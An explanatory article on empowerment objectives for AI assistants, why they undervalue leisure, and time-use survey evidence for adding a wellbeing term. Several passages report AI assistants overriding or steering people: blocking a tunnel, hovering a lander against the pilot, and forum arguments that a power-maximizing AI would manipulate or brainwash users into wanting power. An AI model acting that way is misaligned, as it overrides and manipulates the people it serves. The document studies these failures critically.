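# Adding experienced-wellbeing terms to empowerment objectives to credit leisure

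## What is an empowerment objective, and what was it meant to avoid?

An empowerment objective directs an AI assistant, such as a robot, code-completion program or chatbot, to increase what a person is able to bring about. It deliberately uses no information about what that person wants. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world. The objective therefore credits leisure (time spent on activities that are neither paid work nor necessary upkeep), such as an evening with friends, only for the options it leaves behind. In surveys about how their day felt, people rate socializing and other leisure highly, so some people propose adding a second part to the objective, a wellbeing term that credits how time is spent.

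### Wrong guesses about goals

Assistants are usually built to infer what a person is trying to do and then help with it, but the inference can be wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. When the robot was mistaken or unsure about where the person was heading, it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited on the next square. Standing still gave the robot no further evidence about the goal, so it never corrected its guess, and the two remained stuck until time ran out.

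The blocked square is a small example of the specification problem, the difficulty of writing down or learning an objective that captures what people value, so that pursuing it hard does no harm. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, say this is difficult partly because people pursue their goals imperfectly, may not know what their goals are, and change them. They also cite earlier work in which a slightly wrong reward function (the score that a system learns to maximize) led to catastrophic outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give another reason not to try to learn what individuals want, which is that more than one set of preferences can fit the same behaviour.

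Asking people for ratings does not solve this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude for the risk of leaving users with distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions out of line with their own values. Users gave the riskier conversations higher approval ratings. This is only a correlation, but training an assistant on approval alone would not discourage such conversations.

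A designer who tries to write the objective by hand runs into a philosophical disagreement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its moments feel good rather than bad. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. An empowerment objective lets its designer put off choosing among these theories, but a designer who adds a wellbeing term has to choose.

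### Influence as information

The measure is older than the idea of using it for assistants. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) were thinking about animals and adaptive machines. They objected that engineers had to design and adjust a new utility function for every case, and they wanted one function that would fit all of them. They thought that more sugar around a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money for a person all meant more options. Counting available actions is a crude way to measure options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions, so they used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

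Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that observing one thing tells an observer on average about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Now let a person's actions be the message that goes in and the later state of the world be the message that comes out. If someone who saw only the outcome could work out exactly what the person had done, the actions carried a great deal of influence. If the outcome would have been the same whatever the person did, the mutual information is zero. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the messages can achieve, and empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to outcomes:

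$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n ; S_{t+n})$$

$A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the resulting state, and $p(a^n)$ gives the frequencies with which the person picks each sequence. Klyubin and colleagues took $S$ to be the creature's own sensor readings, so influence it could not perceive did not count. Work on assistants commonly uses the state of the world instead. The maximum is used to score a situation. The person need not pick actions with the frequencies that give the maximum, and can have high empowerment while sitting still.

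In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula collapses into a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, show why. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, or $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$. Without chance the second term is zero. The first is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states:

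$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N$$

Eight reachable states give 3 bits of empowerment, and sixteen give 4. Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose eight buttons sit in a ring, and each produces either its own result or the next button's with equal chance. Each press then leaves one bit of uncertainty about the result, so empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.

Salge and colleagues illustrate the measure with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over two steps, the agent has 25 possible action sequences. In the open, these end on only 13 different squares, which is about 3.7 bits. At the closed end of a corridor, they end on 3, which is about 1.6 bits. The measure therefore favours central, unobstructed positions. It depends on how many squares the agent can reach, not on which squares they are or whether anyone would want to stand on them.

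### The 2020 gridworld test

Du and colleagues gave an assistant the task of empowering another agent. The assistant's reward is $R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$, where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's estimated empowerment, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

Du and colleagues compared the empowerment method with goal inference on a simulated grid. In goal inference, the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The simulated person headed straight for a goal square but was hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the goal was. In the harder arrangement, the person stood at the centre with a block on each of the four sides. The researchers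 ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| What the assistant works from | Person in a corner | Person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, including the true one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Two candidate goals, true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
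| The person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Full knowledge of the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its list of possible goals was short and included the true one. It succeeded just as often and, when starting from the centre, took the person to the goal in roughly half the steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, goal inference failed in nearly half the trials, and its average step counts look better than they should because they leave out those failures. Empowerment succeeded every time but was slower.

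This is good evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the person's goal, though the test's design favored this result. Every goal was a square on the grid, so freedom of movement covered everything the simulated person could want. Exact calculation of empowerment is also feasible only in small worlds. For an experiment with people steering a simulated lunar lander, Du and colleagues instead measured how widely sampled end states varied, which takes less computation.

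### Effective empowerment and goal-based power

Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum. Their effective empowerment measures the information that a person's actions carry under the behaviour the person and the assistant actually follow:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H ; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, which describe how each chooses actions. The human's action at time $t$ is $a_t^H$, the current state is $s_t$, and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. The number $\gamma$, which is below one, gives less weight to later moments. An assistant can estimate this quantity from recorded behaviour, which makes it practical in larger environments. Myers and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that it is linked to how well people do by their own standards.

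In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use a hiker on a mountain to explain the difference between the original measure, which they call potential empowerment, and the later version, effective empowerment. A hiker maximizing potential empowerment goes to the summit, where every trail is available. Effective empowerment is high when the hiker goes down by different trails on different occasions. Similarly, a person facing eight doors who always walks through the same one has 3 bits of potential empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment. Someone who alternates evenly between two of the doors has 1 bit of effective empowerment. The later version therefore gives no credit for options that a person never uses, even one they would treasure.

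Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that a measure of pure information has no clear connection to achieving anything. Theirs counts goals, where a goal is any condition the person might wish the world to meet:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(s,g)$ is the probability, discounted for delay, that person $h$ would attain goal $g$ from state $s$ by pursuing it. If eight goals are certain to be attained when pursued and the rest are unattainable, the result is again 3 bits. The exponent $\zeta$ must exceed 1, and Heitzig and Potham consider 2 the natural choice. Their 2025 paper shows that such an exponent favors reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each attainable with probability one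 half. With an exponent of 1, that sum is also 2, so the two people are equally powerful. With an exponent of 2, the second person's sum falls to 1, or 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham call their approach goal-agnostic because the assistant considers all the goals a person might have and forms no belief about which one the person holds. The assistant still needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham expect to extract the goals from large language models, using statistics about people in general, so the assistant would have some information about human aims but none about the individual.

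Although they differ, these are all option-counting metrics. They score a situation by how many distinguishable outcomes or goals a person can reach from it, regardless of how valuable each one is.

### The approach in late 2026

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models. Its method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to fill in text that a language model finds predictable and to stop where the next words become hard to predict. The reasoning is that predictable text involves no real decision, so the person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. The method scores a continuation by the negative logarithm of its estimated probability, so a continuation with a probability of one in eight scores 3 bits. This score is a rough estimate of an upper bound on effective empowerment over a single action, which is very different from the channel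 capacity used in 2005.

The researchers tested the Empower assistant with 18 programmers, who each also used an untrained version of the same model that offered suggestions of limited length. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose Empower. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). With a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to imitate human code. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where the aim is fixed in advance and test cases determine whether the program works. In a lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the researchers say these are, to their knowledge, the first results showing that an AI assistant can learn to empower the person it works with in a real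 setting.

Most other recent work is theory and simulation, and much of it concerns what can go wrong. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a bystander on the grid with the user. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compared the original measure with the goal-based one. They prove that an assistant maximizing channel capacity can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have, instead of one that would let the person attain all of those goals. They also scored random simulated environments by empowerment, by goal-based power and by how much a person's path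 reveals about the goal. The scores agreed on the best state about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective by itself.

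## Why does leisure earn so little when options are counted?

An option-counting metric scores an activity only by how many outcomes the person can reach afterward. Three hours of good conversation and three hours in a waiting room get the same score if they leave the person with the same number of options.

Suppose a person can spend a free evening taking a course, having dinner with friends or watching television. The course leaves 8 distinguishable outcomes within reach, perhaps because it qualifies the person for new kinds of work, while dinner and television leave 4 each. The course therefore scores 3 bits, and dinner and television both score 2, even if the person loves these friends and finds the programme dull.

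### Having an option and taking it

Leisure counts towards the score as an available option. Before the evening begins, all three activities are open, and if none of their outcomes overlap, the person can reach 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits. An assistant that cancelled the dinner would lower the score to about 3.6 bits by leaving only 12 outcomes. But going to the dinner leaves the person at 2 bits, and nothing in the score offsets that drop. Effective empowerment, which credits only the options a person uses, would reward someone for going to dinner on some evenings and staying in on others. But it would be rewarding the variation, and alternating between television and ironing could earn just as much.

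Some objectives add up a person's power over time instead of measuring it once at the end. The three hours then count toward the sum, but only through how much power the person has at each moment. Heitzig and Potham explicitly assume this and call it "momentism", meaning that the value of a stretch of time depends only on its sequence of power scores. An hour at the dinner table therefore counts only for what the person could bring about from there.

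None of this does much harm while the assistant only clears obstacles, because a robot that moves blocks out of the way leaves the person to decide where to go. But an assistant that can influence how people spend their time, by filling a calendar, giving advice, managing a budget or persuading, can act on the 1-bit difference. How strongly it does so depends on how hard it maximizes. Heitzig and Potham's assistant picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is an action's score in bits and $\beta$ is the degree of maximization. If such an assistant booked the person's evenings using only the scores above, with $\beta = 1$ it would book the course half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With $\beta = 5$ it would book the course on 94% of evenings and dinner on 3%.

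Simulated assistants have steered people, or programs standing in for people, away from places with few options. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post by Jacob Cannell (2022) arguing that advanced AI should mainly aim to empower humanity, describes a gridworld experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques. Their assistant tried to keep as many squares as possible within another agent's reach. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked that agent from entering a tunnel that offered few moves but led to a large reward. A commenter under the post cites the lunar lander experiment by Du and colleagues, in which too much weight on empowerment made the assistant override the pilot and hover. The pilot wanted to land, but a craft on the ground has fewer places left to go.

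A longer planning horizon fixed the tunnel problem, and Cannell expects it to fix the lander problem too. In a realistic mission, the fuel would run out, a crash would kill the pilot, and a safe landing would allow years of further activity. This is a fair reply about landing, which makes other things possible, but it helps less with an evening of leisure whose value doesn't depend on what it leads to.

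### The same count in economics

Economists arrived at a similar metric while trying to measure freedom. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that standard consumer theory values a set of affordable options only by the one the person picks. Under that theory, the person would lose nothing if every other option vanished. Sen asked whether having a choice might matter in itself, not just as a way to get the best option.

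Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus, or sets of available options, by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which menu offers more freedom.

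Each of the three axioms sounds reasonable. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking satisfying all three is what they called "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

The evening's activities can illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, a menu with only dinner offers as much freedom as a menu with only television. By the third axiom, they still tie when the course is added to both, so {dinner, course} ties with {television, course}. The course alone also ties with ironing alone, by the first axiom, and adding television to both shows that {television, course} ties with {television, ironing}. Therefore {dinner, course} ties with {television, ironing}. The same steps show that any two menus of equal size tie, and the second axiom ensures that a larger menu ranks above a smaller one.

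Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one produces the result. If a second option must not reduce freedom but need not add to it, the only additional ranking allowed is one in which all menus tie. If, in addition, adding the same option to both menus must preserve their ranking but removing a shared option need not, counts can stop at a ceiling, so that a sixth option might add nothing to five. All these rankings still ignore what the options are, because the first axiom ranks a menu containing only a superb option equal to a menu containing only a dreadful one. Foster thinks this makes sense if nothing is known about the quality of the options. Where people's preferences are available, he argues, anyone who keeps the axiom has to explain why the measure should ignore them.

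Sen objects that counting ignores how good the options are. A count assigns the same freedom to someone choosing among three dreary evenings as to someone choosing among three lovely ones. In his 1987 lecture, Sen had already argued that measuring what people are able to do and be means weighting some abilities more than others, a task he called "inescapably evaluational". Foster suggests that without the first axiom, the simple count might give way to a weighted one, in which each option adds its own amount; someone would then have to choose the weights.

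Combining the quality and number of options in one measure can also reverse the ranking of two menus when both gain the same option. Foster considers averaging the number of options on a menu with a score for the best option. A menu of three options whose best scores 7 gets 5, and a menu of four whose best scores 5 gets 4.5. Adding the same new option, with a score of 8, to both menus raises the first to 6 and the second to 6.5. The order reverses because the best options are now equally good, so only the number of options separates the menus.

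Sen's complaint overlaps with the complaint about leisure, but Sen was concerned with the quality of what a person can choose, while the three-hour example is about the quality of what the person has chosen and is now living through. Option-counting metrics fail to measure either, though a metric could measure one without the other.

### Every possible goal counts alike

The first of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms closely resembles the neutrality axiom behind Heitzig and Potham's goal-based metric. Under the neutrality axiom, a person's power depends only on how attainable the possible goals are, not on which ones are attainable. Suppose someone can certainly see her friends tonight if she tries, but cannot get a particular lamp post painted green. Her power would be the same if she could certainly get the lamp post painted but could not see her friends, with everything else unchanged.

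Heitzig and Potham have a stronger reason than the economists for treating options as equal. Their goal-agnostic assistant forms no belief about what the person wants, so it has no grounds for ranking friends above lamp posts. An economist with access to people's preferences does have such grounds, and so has to defend the choice to ignore them. Heitzig and Potham also mention a middle course, in which the assistant learns which goals a person is likely to hold and gives those more weight, but such an assistant is no longer goal-agnostic.

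Leisure can itself be a goal in this metric, because a goal is any condition of the world that a person might wish for. While the dinner lasts, the person has attained the goal of being at dinner with friends, which adds a full 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. This doesn't credit leisure in particular, because Heitzig and Potham also require every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal. Someone stuck in traffic has therefore attained some goal too, and it adds the same 1.

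The credit also depends on how finely the goals are divided. If the list has one entry for an evening with friends and one for each of forty films, television offers forty attainable goals and friendship offers one. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, tried to avoid this by looking at how different the options are instead of how many there are. That would stop forty similar films from far outweighing an evening with friends, but it would not make that evening worth more than an equally unusual but unpleasant one. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of possible goals, or of how detailed the world model should be, could lead to "wishful thinking".

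### Power that nobody spends

Cannell's post defends empowerment on the ground that nearly everything people want in the long run is easier to get with more wealth, health, knowledge and influence. In the discussion below it he puts this as a formula. Let $V(w_t)$ be how good the world $w_t$ is by the person's own values at time $t$, let $P(w_t)$ be the person's power in that world, and let $f$ be the plan that maximizes whatever it is given. Then, for a wide class of values,

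$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t V(w_t)\right)$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present, and the plan that maximizes power comes to match the plan that maximizes what the person values. The assistant would then not need a detailed model of those values.

The argument is plausible for someone deciding whether to finish school. It is much weaker for tonight's dinner, because it looks so far ahead that any single evening becomes negligible, even though a life is made up of evenings. If taking a course doubles the number of outcomes a person can reach and having dinner leaves that number unchanged, the course scores 1 bit higher every evening, even after a hundred courses, so the score never favours stopping.

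Two commenters, Charlie Steiner and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, made this their main objection. Steiner argued that an AI that aimed only at a person's power would oppose the person using that power, since using it can deplete it. The AI would do best by persuading or altering the person to want power for its own sake. Steiner compared people's changing values to rivers that flow into the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source, so a kind person and a sadist who were both changed to want power would end up alike.

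Byrnes agreed that such an AI would have people accumulate resources without spending them, and also could not see how an empowerment formula would tell two cases apart. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them over on Tuesday for the person to use from then on, which seems good. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday the person gathers resources more effectively, which seems terrible.

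Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them directly than to turn them into better earners. He also argued that it would have to preserve a person's identity, because otherwise there would be no continuing person to empower. Steiner replied that the AI would still look for the most powerful being that passed the identity test. Cannell partly accepted a milder charge, that the AI would erase the practical differences between a person and the most long-term-minded version of that person. The post says that using clever words to nudge people towards greater future power looks like "fairly low hanging fruit". Such nudging is the relevant danger for an assistant that talks to people about their plans, and it requires no brainwashing. Cannell also agreed that a long view favours saving over spending, and suggested using learned human values for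 the short term or adjusting how steeply the objective discounts the future.

### Does fun build power?

Cannell also defends empowerment by arguing that leisure often gives people more options than it seems to. In the post, he derives curiosity, the drive for social status and fun from empowerment, and says that video games succeed because they give players an exaggerated sense of gaining it. If he is right, an assistant that maximized empowerment would have reason to keep much of the fun in people's lives.

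Byrnes distinguished two things this could mean. People might be born wanting power and then learn that play and friendship help them get it, or they might be born wanting play and friendship because those wants led their ancestors to power and so to more descendants. Byrnes rejected the first account because children and animals play long before they could know that it will do them any good. On the second account, people want fun for its own sake, and its usefulness explains only how they came to want it. An assistant that valued fun for its usefulness would therefore want something different for people than they want for themselves.

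Cannell said he mostly meant the second account, though he thought people also learn the usefulness of some things, such as money, quickly and fairly directly. This concedes a good deal, because if evolution made certain activities enjoyable because they once built power, enjoyment and power will tend to go together but need not match on a given evening.

Steiner made a related point about maximization, using the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that human values come down to a liking for surprising ways of compressing information. Steiner agreed that music is compressible, but said a machine searching for the best possible source of surprising compression would not produce music. Similarly, friendship may leave people with more power than loneliness does, but a search for the most empowering evening would not necessarily arrive at friendship.

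Another commenter gave Cannell the example of a tourist who pays to go deep into the ocean in a submarine and gives up many options while down there. Cannell replied that most examples of "spending" power really convert one kind of power into another. The tourist comes back with knowledge and a good story, and someone who spends money on an evening with friends turns financial power into social power.

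If the reply is right, spending the three free hours at dinner with friends might leave 8 outcomes within reach instead of 4, because friends help one another, pass on news and make introductions. An expensive meal eaten alone offers none of this, so we can suppose it leaves 4, as television does.

| How the person spends the three hours | Outcomes and bits as first described | Outcomes and bits if company builds options |
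|---|---|---|
| Course | 8 (3 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| Dinner with friends | 4 (2 bits) | 8 (3 bits) |
| Television | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| Expensive meal alone | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |

Dinner now ties with the course, which is probably closer to the truth about friendship than the original numbers were. But its third bit comes from the friends' value as contacts. A dinner with well-connected strangers that left 16 outcomes within reach would score 1 bit higher. If the friends were moving abroad for good the next morning and could no longer help, the dinner might fall back to 4 outcomes and score below the course again, even though the evening would be the same and the person might care about it more than usual.

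The meal eaten alone still loses by 1 bit. Cannell names an expensive meal eaten at home alone as a true case of giving up long-term power for short-term pleasure, and says that an agent optimizing purely for empowerment would always choose the power. He expects such cases to matter less in a distant future where people can have any pleasure at any time for free. For people today, he accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what they value, which he says is why his post's title includes the word "almost".

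## What do time-use surveys show about how leisure feels?

An objective that credits an evening with friends for its own sake needs some measure of how the evening felt. Psychologists and economists measure this by asking people what they did on a particular day and how they felt while doing it. On average, people report feeling better during leisure than during work, but the gap is large for some kinds of leisure and small for others. These averages are also poor predictors of how a given person would feel during an extra hour of the same activity.

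### From real-time prompts to telephone interviews

The most direct method is experience sampling. Participants carry a handheld computer that prompts them several times a day to record where they are, what they were just doing, whom they are with and how strongly they feel several feelings, such as happiness, anger or tiredness. Because they answer on the spot, they rely little on memory. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, note that many researchers regard this method as the gold standard, but that it is too expensive and too demanding of participants for large representative samples.

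The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM) is a cheaper substitute, which Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, tried out on 909 employed women. The women came to a central location in Texas and worked through four packets of questions in order:

1. They rated their satisfaction with life, health and work, so that the later questions could not colour these answers.
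2. They wrote a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes.
3. For each episode, they noted the start and end times, the activity, the place and the company. They then rated twelve feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").
4. They answered questions about personality and work.

Participants wrote the diary before rating their feelings because people remember feelings better once they have a particular lunch or journey in mind. Otherwise they tend to rely on general beliefs about lunches and journeys. The researchers did not collect the diaries, so people could include private details. The exercise usually took 45 to 75 minutes, and each participant received $75.

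That is still a lot to ask of a national sample, so Krueger and colleagues designed a telephone version, the Princeton Affect and Time Survey (PATS). Between May and August 2006, the polling company Gallup interviewed 3,982 people across the United States. Each person described the whole previous day, which averaged about 18 episodes. A computer then picked three fifteen-minute intervals at random, each from a different episode, and the person rated how happy, interested, stressed, sad, tired and in pain they had felt during each interval, on the same 0 to 6 scale.

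The US government later added similar questions to the American Time Use Survey, a telephone survey of how people aged 15 and over spent the previous day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files*, this Well-Being Module ran throughout 2010, 2012 and 2013 and from March to December 2021. Interviewers asked people how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they felt during three randomly selected activities, excluding sleep and grooming, and how meaningful they found each one. The 2021 Well-Being Module is still the newest. The survey's next new module is due in January 2027, but its planned questions are about the use of AI tools, not feelings, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

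### Adding up a day

Krueger and colleagues measure a person's wellbeing over a day by multiplying the length of each episode by the average feeling during it, then adding up the results:

$$U = \sum_j h_j \bar{v}_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the number of hours in episode $j$ and $\bar{v}_j$ is the average feeling. If the feeling is a rating on the 0 to 6 scale, the total is in rating-hours, where one rating-hour is one point sustained for one hour. The total estimates experienced utility, which is how good or bad moments feel while people live them, summed over time.

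The formula assumes that how an episode feels does not depend on how much time the person spends on other activities. Krueger and colleagues mention exercise as a possible exception, since it may lift someone's mood for the rest of the day. In PATS, the happiness of people who exercised rose as the exercise approached and declined afterwards.

Their second measure, the U-index, is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is a negative one:

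$$\text{U-index} = \frac{\sum_j I_j h_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

$I_j$ is 1 if the highest-rated negative feeling in episode $j$ is rated above the highest-rated positive one, and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as pleasant. A group's U-index is the average of its members' U-indexes. For PATS, Krueger and colleagues compared happiness with stress, sadness and pain.

Here is an invented day, with 16 waking hours:

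| Episode | Hours | Happy | Strongest negative feeling | Rating-hours of happiness | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 4 | 3 | 32 | No |
| Commuting | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Housework | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Dinner with friends | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 | No |
| Television | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | No |

The day totals 63 rating-hours, an average rating of about 3.9. Three of the 16 hours are unpleasant, so the U-index is about 19%, close to the 18.6% that Krueger and colleagues found in PATS.

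The U-index has the advantage of depending only on which feeling is strongest. If two people's feelings come in the same order, they will have the same U-index even if one uses the whole scale and the other never gives a rating below 2 or above 4, though their totals will differ. But the U-index ignores how pleasant a pleasant episode is. If the dinner had been rated 6 instead of 5, the day would have gained 3 rating-hours and the U-index would not have changed. An assistant that only tried to lower the U-index would help people avoid unpleasant episodes, but it would have no reason to prefer the dinner to the television.

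### Ratings by activity

Krueger and colleagues compared average happiness during common activities in PATS with ratings from the randomly recruited part of the Texas DRM sample:

| Activity | PATS | DRM |
|---|---|---|
| Housework | 3.77 | 4.10 |
| Commuting | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Working | 3.82 | 3.74 |
| Watching television | 3.91 | 4.32 |
| Relaxing | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| Child care | 4.59 | 4.06 |
| Socializing | 4.74 | 4.48 |
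| Prayer or worship | 4.97 | 4.56 |
| Exercising | 5.09 | 4.77 |

Exercise ranks first in both columns, and work is at or near the bottom. But the surveys differ on the size of the gaps between kinds of leisure. Socializing rates 0.83 points higher than television in PATS but only 0.16 higher in the DRM. Over a three-hour evening, that is about 2.5 rating-hours in PATS and 0.5 in the DRM. This may be partly because the Texas sample consisted of employed women, while PATS covered men and women in and out of work. Krueger and colleagues also suspect that people interviewed by telephone may think more about the activity in general and less about the particular episode.

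Television is the weakest form of leisure in the table. In PATS, people felt slightly less happy while watching it than over the day as a whole (3.91 against 4.13), but also less stressed. Exercise has the highest happiness rating but also above-average pain, which a wellbeing term based only on happiness ratings would miss.

Education, which includes the evening course from the earlier example, does badly on these measures. People in PATS rated their happiness during education at 3.62 on average, and its U-index was 32.3%, compared with 18.1% for television and 13.5% for socializing. Of the twenty kinds of activity that Krueger and colleagues compared, only caring for another adult had a higher U-index. The education figures rest on just 143 episodes and cover much more than evening courses. Still, an activity can easily open up new options without being enjoyable at the time, and a wellbeing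 term would have to settle that conflict.

*A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2026) separates kinds of leisure that the table combines or omits. It uses all four years of the American module to compare eight types of activity among 11,144 people. Happiness was highest during "receptive arts", such as concerts, museums and listening to music, and lowest during reading. Social engagement was about average, which surprised the researchers, but their category included hosting parties, attending meetings and arguing with family.

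Reading may look worse than it is. Bone and colleagues point out that people often read just before sleep or when they have no energy for anything more active, so they might feel tired or low whatever they were doing.

### Company and quantity

How people feel varies with who they are with as well as what they are doing. In PATS, the U-index for men was 18.3% when they were alone and 11.8% when they were with friends. For women, the figures were 21.9% and 12.8%. Time with a boss had the highest U-index for both, at 46.9% for men and 30.5% for women.

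People also tend to do different things alone than in company, so a fairer test compares the same activity with and without other people. Folk and Dunn (2025), in *Everything Is Better Together*, did this for more than 80 activities, using 105,766 episodes from 41,094 people in the American survey. In all but one of 297 comparisons, each covering one activity in one year, people were happier when interacting with someone. The exception was cleaning up the kitchen in 2021 (Sima, *Doing almost anything is better with friends, research finds*, 2025). People were happier in company even when reading, commuting or managing finances.

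The consistency is impressive, but it does not prove that being with other people caused the happiness. Sima notes that reading alone at home may be very different from reading with others at a book club. A survey can record very different experiences as the same activity.

*What does a good day look like?* (Folk, Henninger and Dunn, 2026) examined how much time people spent on each activity on good days. In 2013 and 2021, interviewers had also asked people whether the previous day was better than, the same as or worse than a typical day of that kind. The study left out the worse days and used a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to distinguish better days from typical ones by how people had spent their time. The data covered 9,286 people in 2013 and 6,196 in 2021. The model classified days with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing,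 so knowing which activities people did and for how long helps identify better days but leaves much unexplained.

The chance of a good day rose over the first two hours of socializing and hardly rose after that. In 2021, it levelled off before one hour. These figures leave out some time spent with friends, because the survey's coders assign each stretch of time to a single main activity. A long dinner with friends might count as eating, and a game of tennis with them as sport. When Folk and colleagues counted all the time spent with friends, whatever the activity, the chance of a good day kept rising for five or six hours.

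Work had no relation to good days for the first six hours, after which the chance of a good day fell quickly. Any amount of relaxing and leisure went with a lower chance of a good day, even though people in PATS gave relaxing a respectable 4.49. The two categories differ, since the PATS rating leaves out television, while television and films made up about 70% of the relaxing time that Folk and colleagues studied. Folk and colleagues also suggest that people relax more when they already feel down. If so, an assistant that cut someone's relaxing time would do nothing about the bad mood and might make the day worse.

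### Happiness and meaning

People can enjoy an activity without finding it worthwhile, or find it worthwhile without enjoying it. In the American module, respondents rate their feelings from 0 to 6 and use the same scale to answer "how meaningful did you consider what you were doing?" (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2017, *The Measure Matters*).

Bone and colleagues calculated how often people gave the top rating to each of eight types of activity. Religious and spiritual activities came first (76%), followed by volunteering (58%), social engagement (54%) and physical activity (51%). Reading came last (34%). Although volunteering ranked second for meaning, people were less happy during it than during physical activity. The researchers suspect this is because the category includes much administrative work.

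Passive leisure and paid work can also rate differently on pleasure than on meaning. Bone and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often rated physical activity as more meaningful than passive leisure, such as relaxing or looking at a screen. In *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, White and Dolan (2009) adapted the DRM to ask about thoughts as well as feelings. They found that people considered some activities rewarding even though they were relatively low in pleasure, such as work and time with children.

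The choice of survey question therefore matters to a designer who wants to credit leisure. People rate an evening of relaxing as happier than an evening at work, but ratings of meaning or reward could narrow that lead or reverse it. Work also tends to bring money, skills and contacts, so an option-counting metric already favors it. A wellbeing term based only on ratings of reward might reinforce that bias instead of correcting it.

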